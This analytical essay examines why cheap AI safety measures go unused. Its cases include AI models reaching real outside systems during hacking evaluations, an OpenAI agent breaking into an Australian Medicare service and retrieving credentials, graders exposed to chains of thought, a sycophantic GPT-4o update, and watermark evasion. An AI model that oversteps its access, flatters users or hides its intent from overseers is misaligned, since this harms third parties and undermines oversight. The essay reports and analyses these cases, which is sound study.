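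The other side made concessions too. Shlegeris's essay accepts that one team cannot contain every technique, and a defender of the scenario agreed that some of the employees would need a political skill that is unusual among safety researchers. Another commenter backed Shah for a reason that has little to do with Google's size. Engineers tend to move on as soon as a system just about works, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. (The same fear slows the patching of ordinary software.)

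Anthropic's experience with its classifiers supports Shah's view of safeguards that have to act before an answer reaches the user. Anthropic is much younger than Google and has far fewer products, but the infrastructure work alone still took 14 people. Shah's exception for after-the-fact monitoring also looks sound. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has extended this monitoring to most internal use of its AI agents. Such monitoring takes little work to integrate, but it gives weaker protection because it can only detect harm that has already happened.

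### An internet connection that nobody checked

Cutting a test machine off from the internet is one of the oldest and simplest precautions in computing. Anthropic relied on it when testing its models' hacking skills. The model has to find hidden text on a practice machine, and runs without the usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers can measure what it can do.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its fuller account in September added a fourth. Each time, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environments. The first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding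 between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open.

The earliest incident was in January, so the mistaken assumption lasted about six months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI reported on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the review began and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It accepts that checking the connections beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A basic check is a few lines of code that try to reach an outside address and stop the test if they succeed.

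The clean-up took far more work. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed a batch that also had internet access. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail. It found no further case as serious. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks and arranged for METR to investigate. Anthropic itself therefore bore much of the burden of the missing check, which makes the omission look more like a mistake than a calculated refusal.

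That spring Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, so a general lack of spending on security doesn't explain why the connection was left open. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those in third parties' environments. In those environments, each company could assume that the other had closed the connection.

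Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, and run a monitor that can end the test. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. Each of these steps is simple, but every partner has to repeat them for as long as the tests continue, and somebody has to make sure they do.

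Both the open connection and the models' behaviour contributed to the incidents. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September, after finding that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

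### A training rule broken by accident

Another precaution nominally requires almost no work. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad intentions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the better attempts. If the grader can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and reveals less. The precaution is therefore to keep the chain of thought out of the grader's input.

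Anthropic reported in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let graders see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error occurred only in office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

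Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error of this kind in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood suggests that a reviewer who knew what to look for could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random samples. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that none of the 100 is faulty is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error at least 99 times in 100.

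Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It suspects that many groups inside Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all, though it calls this account wild speculation.

Anthropic's fix took far more work. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and let them back in only after they were fixed. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also used the freeze to deal with broken tasks and tasks on which models could cheat, so only part of the work went into this one fix. But it traced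 the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time, so a lasting repair may take more than Redwood's couple of person-weeks.

Later models had the same problem. According to a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report carried by Webull, an investment platform, the exposure occurred in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. Developers also try to keep test material out of training data, since a model that has seen a test may pass it without being safe. The Next Web reports that a Claude model asked by Anthropic to review the report pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training.

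OpenAI has made the same mistake with chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models, including in 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood mostly accepts OpenAI's evidence that this did little damage, but cannot rule out that the models learned to leave out rare but important signs of bad intentions. OpenAI discovered the exposure only after building a system to detect such errors automatically and running it over past training.

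## Who notices the problem, and who owns the fix?

Redwood suspected that nobody at Anthropic had the job of checking every training task for reasoning exposed to graders. If so, a stronger warning about the risk would not have helped much, because Anthropic already knew that graders should not see the reasoning.

A cheap safeguard can go unused because nobody with authority has noticed the problem, or because many people have noticed but none of them has a duty to act. The two cases look the same from outside but need different remedies. A company that has overlooked a danger needs a test, an alarm or an employee who speaks up. If the danger is already common knowledge, another warning will probably be ignored too, and managers need to make somebody responsible. The internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests was left open mostly because nobody noticed it, though the missing check also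 had no clear owner.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company published an explanation a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. For each, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. This update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting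 sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so only a test of the combined model could have caught the problem.

OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published behaviour specification explicitly discouraged it. Researchers were also studying two related problems, users' emotional reliance on the model and its tendency to mirror them. None of this had produced a test that a new version had to pass before release.

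The tests OpenAI did run gave good results. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each model before launch, and some said this one felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

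OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few testers' impressions. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

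The people who made that decision are easy to judge too harshly. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, and a company that held back every model that felt slightly off might never release one. The more serious failure came earlier. Someone needed to be responsible for turning a line in the specification into a test, and to have the authority to stop a launch if the model did badly on it, but OpenAI's account mentions no one with that job. The researchers' work was not yet part of the release process, so the testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers.

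The missing test need not have been expensive. Suppose staff write 500 prompts in which a user holds a mistaken belief or proposes something rash. They run these through the old and new versions and have another model judge whether each answer panders to the user. If each answer and its judging take 2,000 tokens, the test uses two million tokens and costs $20 at an assumed $10 per million. If the old version pandered 20% of the time and the new one 30%, the difference would be more than three and a half times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. Writing good prompts and agreeing on what counts as pandering would cost far more than $20. Someone senior would also have to decide how large an increase should stop a launch, which is part of the attention the test requires.

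After the rollback OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement. Some updates would first go to volunteers, and the company would announce even subtle changes. (It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.)

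OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Of the changes, this comes closest to creating an owner, because somebody has to give the approval, but OpenAI did not say who.

### Four weeks to send an email

A year later OpenAI was slow to report a break-in by one of its own AI agents, though reporting it would have taken even less work. In June 2026 the agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency in September.

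The agent ran on an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

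In November an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those messages.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare service | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
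| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found out only because other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which led the company to search its records for similar cases. Finding breaches after the fact is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October the search covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 graphics chips and cost more than $500,000 a day.

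The 29 days after 12 August are harder to explain, because the security team knew by then. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also testified that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, which explains why they wrote to a public inbox for security tip-offs and not to a minister. He said they had also been trying to work out a standard for notices that no law required. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that notifying was at their discretion.

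Kwon's testimony suggests that OpenAI had people who could investigate a breach but no settled rule on when to stop investigating and tell the victim. Without a deadline, it is easy to justify one more check. Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations and false alarms would have wasted their time. But after four weeks of checking, the notice was still inaccurate. OpenAI's email to Services Australia said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

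Self-interest may also have delayed the email. It was easy to write, but it led to a government task force, a public apology and questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Anyone at the company who foresaw this had a reason to wait. But Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, so a company set on hiding it could have kept quiet. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that on 16 September OpenAI published six other cases of misbehaving models, apparently without mentioning this one. That is weak evidence of concealment, because OpenAI's rules set a slower publication process for cases that affect third parties. The public record does not show how much reluctance contributed to the delay.

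OpenAI now notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. Kwon said it had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, so four weeks was evidently longer than it needed. The new rule probably wasn't the only reason for the faster notice, because OpenAI had also begun monitoring its training runs in real time and had good reason to hurry after a national scandal.

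Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) took this as a veiled criticism of OpenAI. Anthropic has found no such breach in Australia, so Orr's claim is untested there, but the company published its first three hacking incidents within about a week of identifying them.

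The Australian side lost time too. Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock, but staff checked the tip-off inbox only once a day, and the email sat there for more than 35 hours. The responsible minister admitted that the agency could handle the inbox better, and noted that it also attracts hoaxes. The news took another eight days to reach all the senior people who needed it. A named contact at each end could have shortened the delay at almost no cost.

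Australia may make reporting AI safety incidents a legal duty. The government has accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One is to consider requiring reports within a set time. Another is to explore protections for developers that come forward. Sending an email takes little effort, but reporting an incident can carry risks for the developer, which these protections would reduce.

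### Ten worried employees

OpenAI had safety researchers, expert testers and a security team when these things happened. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris considers a company with much less, where ten employees take seriously the risk that an AI will pursue goals its developers never intended, with catastrophic results. The company's leaders occasionally mention AI risk but don't take this one very seriously. He thinks at least some companies could easily be like this if very powerful AI arrives soon, and that researchers spend too much time planning for a careful developer with a comfortable lead.

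The ten do have some freedom, because the company resembles a start-up, where people who want something done can usually go ahead and do it. They can collect concrete evidence of the danger, make it harder for an AI to escape, and try to build a more trustworthy model. But they have little political capital, and their work can continue only as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate than to fire them.

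The attention a proposal requires matters more to such a team than the money. Suppose ten senior people must each spend an hour on a proposal, and their time is worth $1,000 an hour. The meeting costs $10,000, which a large AI company would hardly notice. But if those people will hear the team out only four times a year, the team's fifth idea has to wait until next year, even if it costs nothing to run. An unpopular proposal may also make them less willing to listen to the next one.

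Shlegeris imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, thought this was far too high. Ten people might be 1% of the research staff, and he would go down from there to perhaps 0.3%, because a safety team needs less computing power than most and its work is less useful to the company. He still thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety work. His main objection was that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder. If he is right, a lack of cooperation would stop the ten sooner than a lack of computing power.

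One commenter listed several reasons why the ten might struggle even with cheap measures. One was that the company might wall its teams off from one another, which the commenter had heard already happens to some extent. The ten could then no longer audit risky projects themselves and would have to persuade someone in every team to do it. If there are ten teams and each has a 90% chance of doing the audit properly, the chance that all of them do is about 35% (0.9 to the power of 10). Shah replied to this point with the remark about poor information flow, which can cut the ten off even if the company doesn't wall off its teams.

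Another danger was that managers might come to see people who worry about misalignment as troublemakers and stop hiring them. The ten would then have to consider whether each objection would make managers less likely to hire more people like them. The commenter also imagined that AI might automate so much of the work that a small trusted group could run the most important project in secret, and the safety team couldn't protect a project they didn't know about.

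A safeguard that depends on one determined employee loses its owner when that employee resigns, whatever the reason. The commenters disagreed about why safety staff had quit AI companies, especially about how many had left in protest. One commenter who had spoken to many of those who quit said that most had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. The same commenter usually advises people to stay if their company has very few safety staff, though this depends on their skills. Others doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much.

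These are opinions about an imaginary company. Several of the people who offered them know AI companies well, and the difficulties they describe are plausible, but they did not count how many cheap measures had failed in these ways. Nobody can test whether the GPT-4o update would still have shipped with an owner in place.

### A free tool that slowed the cutters down

Economists have run an experiment of that kind with football manufacturers. More than 100 companies in Sialkot, Pakistan, together make 30 million footballs a year, using much the same simple process, according to Columbia Business School. Workers cut the ball's panels out of sheets of material, and some of each sheet goes to waste. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe how they invented a new way of cutting to reduce this waste and gave it to a random selection of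 the firms.

Nearly all the firms stood to gain from it, but after 15 months few were using it. Atkin and colleagues found no clear relationship between adoption and the skill of workers or managers, the size of the firm or the quality of its footballs.

They suspected that the way the firms paid their staff discouraged adoption. The cutters, and the printers who work on the panels, typically earn a fixed sum for each piece. They gain nothing when the firm wastes less material, and the new method slowed them down, at least at first. This split incentive means that a cutter who produces 10% fewer pieces while learning earns 10% less, while the proprietor keeps the whole saving.

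To test the idea, the researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that had received the technology. They offered one cutter and one printer per firm a single payment of about a month's earnings if he showed the owner he could use it. That would make up for a 10% loss of pay for ten months, yet two such payments are a small expense for a firm. The offer raised adoption by a statistically significant amount. The technology and the material it saved had not changed, so its low price and its benefit to the firm had evidently not been enough.

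The payment compensated the workers, but it also led them to demonstrate the technology to the proprietor. A proprietor who doesn't cut panels has to rely on the cutters' opinion of a new tool, and these cutters had a reason to criticize it. Some proprietors may have adopted the tool because they saw it work. If so, a good demonstration might achieve part of the effect without any payment.

Each of these firms already had someone who had the authority and money to adopt the technology and would profit from doing so. The result therefore suggests that appointing an owner isn't enough. An owner also needs the cooperation of the people who will use the fix, or at least a reliable way to find out whether their objections are sound.

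An AI company can have a similar split. Suppose a safety team wants a test that delays every launch by two days. The safety team gets credit for the test, while the product team misses its deadline. The executives deciding whether to adopt the test will probably ask the product team how disruptive it would be, much as a proprietor asks the cutters.

The comparison has limits. Software engineers don't earn by the piece, and a late launch may hurt their standing more than their pay. The cutters could expect to speed up with practice, whereas a two-day test takes two days every time. The biggest difference is that a proprietor in Sialkot keeps the money he saves, while most of the benefit of preventing an AI disaster goes to people outside the company. He can also count the sheets he saves, but nobody can observe a disaster that was prevented.

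Compensating staff therefore helps only where the company would gain from the safeguard. The firm in the earlier example would gain $300,000 a year if integration cost nothing. If its engineers resisted because they would lose $20,000 in bonuses, the firm could pay them that amount and still gain $280,000. If integration cost $500,000, the firm would lose $200,000 a year by adopting the safeguard, however it set bonuses.

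Sialkot also had enough similar firms for a fair comparison, while there are only a dozen or so leading AI developers and they differ a great deal. A large developer could still run a version of the experiment on its own teams. It could extend the deadlines of a random half of them by the time a safety test takes, then compare how many teams in each half run the test.

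## What does a safeguard cost a company against its rivals?

Customers who dislike a safeguard may leave if they can get much the same product elsewhere without it. A company can extend a team's deadline to make up for the time a safety test takes, but it has no comparable way to keep those customers. Text watermarking, which hides a pattern in a model's choice of words, is the best-documented case of this problem. OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT by 2023 and asked users how they would react to one. It began marking ChatGPT's text only in November 2026, and only in the European Union, where a new law required it.

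### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" are likely to come next, and few readers would mind which they got. A long answer contains many such choices, and a watermark uses them to leave its pattern.

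InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes the watermarking method that is easiest to follow. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to sort the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so the software does not favour the same words throughout. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. Watermarked text contains more of them than chance predicts.

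If a share g of the vocabulary is green, and G of a text's T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g)).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance predicts. If half the vocabulary is green, chance predicts 200 green tokens in a passage of 400 tokens (about 300 words), with a standard deviation of 10. A watermark that raises the green share to 60% gives about 240 green tokens, so z is 4. An unmarked passage would score that high about once in 30,000 times. In a passage half as long, the same green share gives 120 green tokens where chance predicts 100, so z is only 2.8. An unmarked passage would score that high about once in 400 times.

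Whoever runs the detector has to choose how many green tokens a passage must contain to be flagged. If the detector flags every 400-token passage with at least 224, it wrongly flags just under 1% of unmarked passages and catches about 95% of marked ones. For 200-token passages, a cut-off of 117 gives the same rate of false alarms, but the detector catches only about 69% of marked passages.

Replacing a token weakens the watermark beyond that token, because it also changes the lists for the tokens that follow. Suppose the lists depend on the last three tokens. A token then carries the watermark only if it and those three are unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 66% still carry the watermark (0.9 to the power of 4). If the editor replaces 25%, only about 32% do.

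OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, is more refined than this. A developer can set how much it limits the model's freedom of choice. Its test results still follow much the same pattern as the example (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*; Desmarais, *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*).

| Passage | Detected in the worked example | Detected in OpenAI's tests |
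|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95% | 92% to 95% |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 69% | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced | 61% | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 14% | 17% |

Both columns assume a false-alarm rate of about 1%. OpenAI's figures for unedited text come from answers about psychology. Results for answers about mathematics were substantially worse, since a model has less freedom in how it words a calculation.

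Anthropic uses a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, from a family that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The software replaces the random number normally used to pick each word with one computed from the key and the preceding words. It doesn't use a list of favoured words. Claude still writes "overcast" in one place and "grey" in another, but a person with the key can check whether its choices fit the computed numbers.

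Marking text this way adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model. Anthropic reports that it needs no extra tokens, has a negligible effect on speed and does not change the price of using the model. DeepMind tried its version on part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tests gave a similar result, according to posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026). Building the system and running a detector take staff, but a large developer can easily afford them.

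### What OpenAI's users said

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. The newspaper reported that, according to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the tool had been ready for about a year and the company was divided over whether to release it. Releasing it seemed responsible but could hurt OpenAI's revenue.

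OpenAI had some evidence for that fear. When it surveyed ChatGPT's users in April 2023, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks "and a rival didn't", according to the Journal, as quoted in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024). In the same survey, 69% thought cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations. OpenAI also commissioned a separate survey that month, in which people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one.

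So the question was about a case where a rival had no watermark, and the 30% doesn't show how many users object to watermarks themselves. Some would presumably have accepted one if every chatbot had it, but the published account gives no figure for that case. The answers are also hard to convert into lost business, because "less" could mean a little less, and people often don't do what they say they will in surveys.

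The two surveys are compatible. Teachers, editors and readers benefit from knowing that a machine wrote something, while the people who submit the text risk discovery or a false accusation. OpenAI earns its money from the people who submit the text. In the earlier formula, most of the benefit is an externality, and s, the company's own share of it, is small.

A safeguard also achieves less when only one company adopts it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that a determined cheat can choose another vendor's model, so a watermark used by one company is ineffective and puts that company at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays written by ChatGPT, and 300 of them switch to a rival when the watermark arrives. OpenAI loses 300 users, and the watermark can expose at most 700 of the 1,000 students.

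### What changed in 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

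A Californian or Chinese company must comply with the EU's marking rule if people in the EU use its system's output. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) adds that open-source systems are not exempt, though source code is. But people who run an open model on their own machines control how it generates text and can leave out the watermark, so the law reduces the supply of unmarked text without ending it.

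The European Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply. It sets a minimum of two marking techniques for most content, but allows a watermark alone for ordinary text, which can't carry a signed label as an image file can. Text under 200 tokens is exempt. Signatories must offer a way to detect their watermark, with free access for regulators, journalists and researchers, among others. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that its measures are adequate, and can expect closer scrutiny. About 190 organisations had signed by 31 July. The signatories include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*.

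Google acted before the law applied. The newsletter writer mvidmar wrote in mid-2026 that Google was the only company in the world with a text watermark in production, and that it was used in Gemini.

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, citing the EU law. The company marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with watermarks, including several released well before August. On six of the older models, the watermark may fail if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

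OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, announced that the company would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex only for users in the EU. Customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Clubic, citing Le Monde, reports that marking in ChatGPT began in November. Mistral followed on the day of the deadline. Its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes a watermark that is always on in its Vibe app and off by default for software developers.

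William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that the transition ended on 2 December. No fine for unmarked text seems to have become public in the first few days after that. National supervision may be limited at first. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator PTS checks compliance, but its assignment expires on 31 December, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026). PTS then becomes part of a new agency whose instructions do not mention supervision under the AI Act.

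Within about four months of the law's start date, three companies that had not been marking text began to do so. Rijo reports that OpenAI presented the step as a response to the AI Act and acknowledged the technology's limits, so a better detector does not explain the timing.

### Putting a price on the fear

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. If the nearly 30% of users who said they would use ChatGPT less cut their use by a sixth on average, and revenue fell in proportion, OpenAI would lose about 5% of its revenue, or $2.5 billion a year. If the watermark and its detector needed 25 staff at $1 million each, they would cost $25 million a year, a hundredth of that loss.

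The 5% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At $50 billion in revenue, losing just 0.05% would cost as much as the 25 staff, and OpenAI couldn't have been sure from any survey that its loss would stay below that. Its executives could accept that the watermark cost almost nothing to run and still consider it one of the more expensive safety measures available.

Some corrections lower the estimate. A customer who leaves no longer uses computing power, so if half of the revenue went on serving customers, losing $2.5 billion in revenue would reduce profit by $1.25 billion. Students who cheat on free accounts bring in little money. OpenAI was also much smaller when it ran the survey, so the same percentage loss would have been fewer dollars, though it would still have mattered.

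The law changed this calculation by adding a penalty for unmarked text, of up to $1.5 billion for OpenAI (3% of $50 billion). It also placed OpenAI's main rivals under the same duty, so a European user who dislikes watermarks has fewer alternatives. Suppose the EU provides $10 billion of OpenAI's revenue. If 5% of that left because only ChatGPT had a watermark, OpenAI would lose $500 million. If its main rivals had watermarks too and only 1% left, it would lose $100 million, and a 1-in-15 chance of the maximum fine would be enough to justify marking.

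Nobody has published a measurement of what marking has cost. Anthropic's watermark annoyed some people. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to record where a text came from. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts have rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing, and the test on Gemini's users supports them. But a customer who believes the claim may still leave, so a safeguard can cost a company business even when it doesn't harm the product.

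Business users have a more practical complaint. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press office that uses Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI mark on a text that people wrote. The risk is small for proofreading, since the watermark can attach only to the few words that Claude changes, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that only the provider with the key can test for the watermark, so a writer cannot independently check an accusation.

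InfoQ reports that a free tool for removing watermarks received thousands of endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day. This is good evidence that people dislike watermarks, but not that companies lose sales over them, because people who can remove a watermark have less reason to switch suppliers.

Differences between the companies' policies could eventually show more clearly whether watermarks drive business customers away. Anthropic marks the text it supplies to other software firms, while OpenAI and Mistral let the customer decide. If watermarks do drive customers away, some should move from Claude to the other two. Price, quality and new releases also affect such moves, so a researcher would need the companies' sales records to isolate the effect of watermarks.

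### Was the tool simply not good enough?

OpenAI gave other reasons for its delay. In August 2024 it said that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that watermarks might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a non-native language. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, recalls the concern that even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them across ChatGPT's output. If these were the real reasons, the unused watermark is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

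The technical concerns were sound. Suppose teachers run 10,000 essays of 400 tokens through the detector, and ChatGPT wrote 1,000 of them. At OpenAI's reported rates, the detector flags 950 of the ChatGPT essays and 90 of the 9,000 that students wrote, so about 9% of the flagged students are innocent. If the cheating students replace a quarter of the words in their essays, the detector catches 170 of the ChatGPT essays and still flags the 90 student-written ones, which raises the innocent share to about 35%.

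With a stricter cut-off, the detector flags fewer innocent people but misses more cheats. In the worked example, a cut-off of 240 green tokens would reduce false alarms from nearly 1 in 100 to about 1 in 30,000, but the detector would miss almost half of the marked passages even if nobody had edited them.

In a study, the European Commission (2026) calls existing techniques for marking text promising, though with reservations. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the Act's standards by itself.

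False accusations are a reason to restrict the detector, but they need not stop a company from marking its text. A teacher who doesn't have the detector can't accuse anyone because of a watermark. In 2026, OpenAI limited the detector to researchers and expert organisations that it approves. It could have tried this in 2023. A restricted detector would have been less useful to schools, but it could have helped researchers who study propaganda or spam.

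OpenAI doesn't usually wait until a mark is impossible to remove before using it. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company has attached Content Credentials, the industry's shared but easily removed record of a file's origin, to its images since 2024. It added a sturdier watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Text is harder to mark durably than images are, so the comparison with text isn't exact.

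OpenAI's decision to mark text only in the EU is consistent with both a fear of losing customers and a sincere belief that the watermark does users more harm than good. Either motive would lead a company to limit the watermark to places where the law requires it. OpenAI's stated reason is that a regional start gives it room to learn from real use.

Neither explanation fully accounts for Google, which watermarked Gemini's text even though its rivals did not mark theirs and its technique had the same basic weaknesses. Perhaps few of its users knew about the watermark, or Google thought the risk worth taking for a technique it had developed itself. The competitive disadvantage made watermarking unattractive to OpenAI but did not stop every company from using it.

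OpenAI most likely had several reasons, and the fear of losing users probably helps to explain why it withheld the watermark itself and not just the detector. The reasons also overlap, because if only one company marks its text, only its customers can be falsely accused on the basis of a watermark, and those who worry about this have a reason to switch. Better detection would reduce this worry but make the watermark even less welcome to people who want to hide their use of AI.

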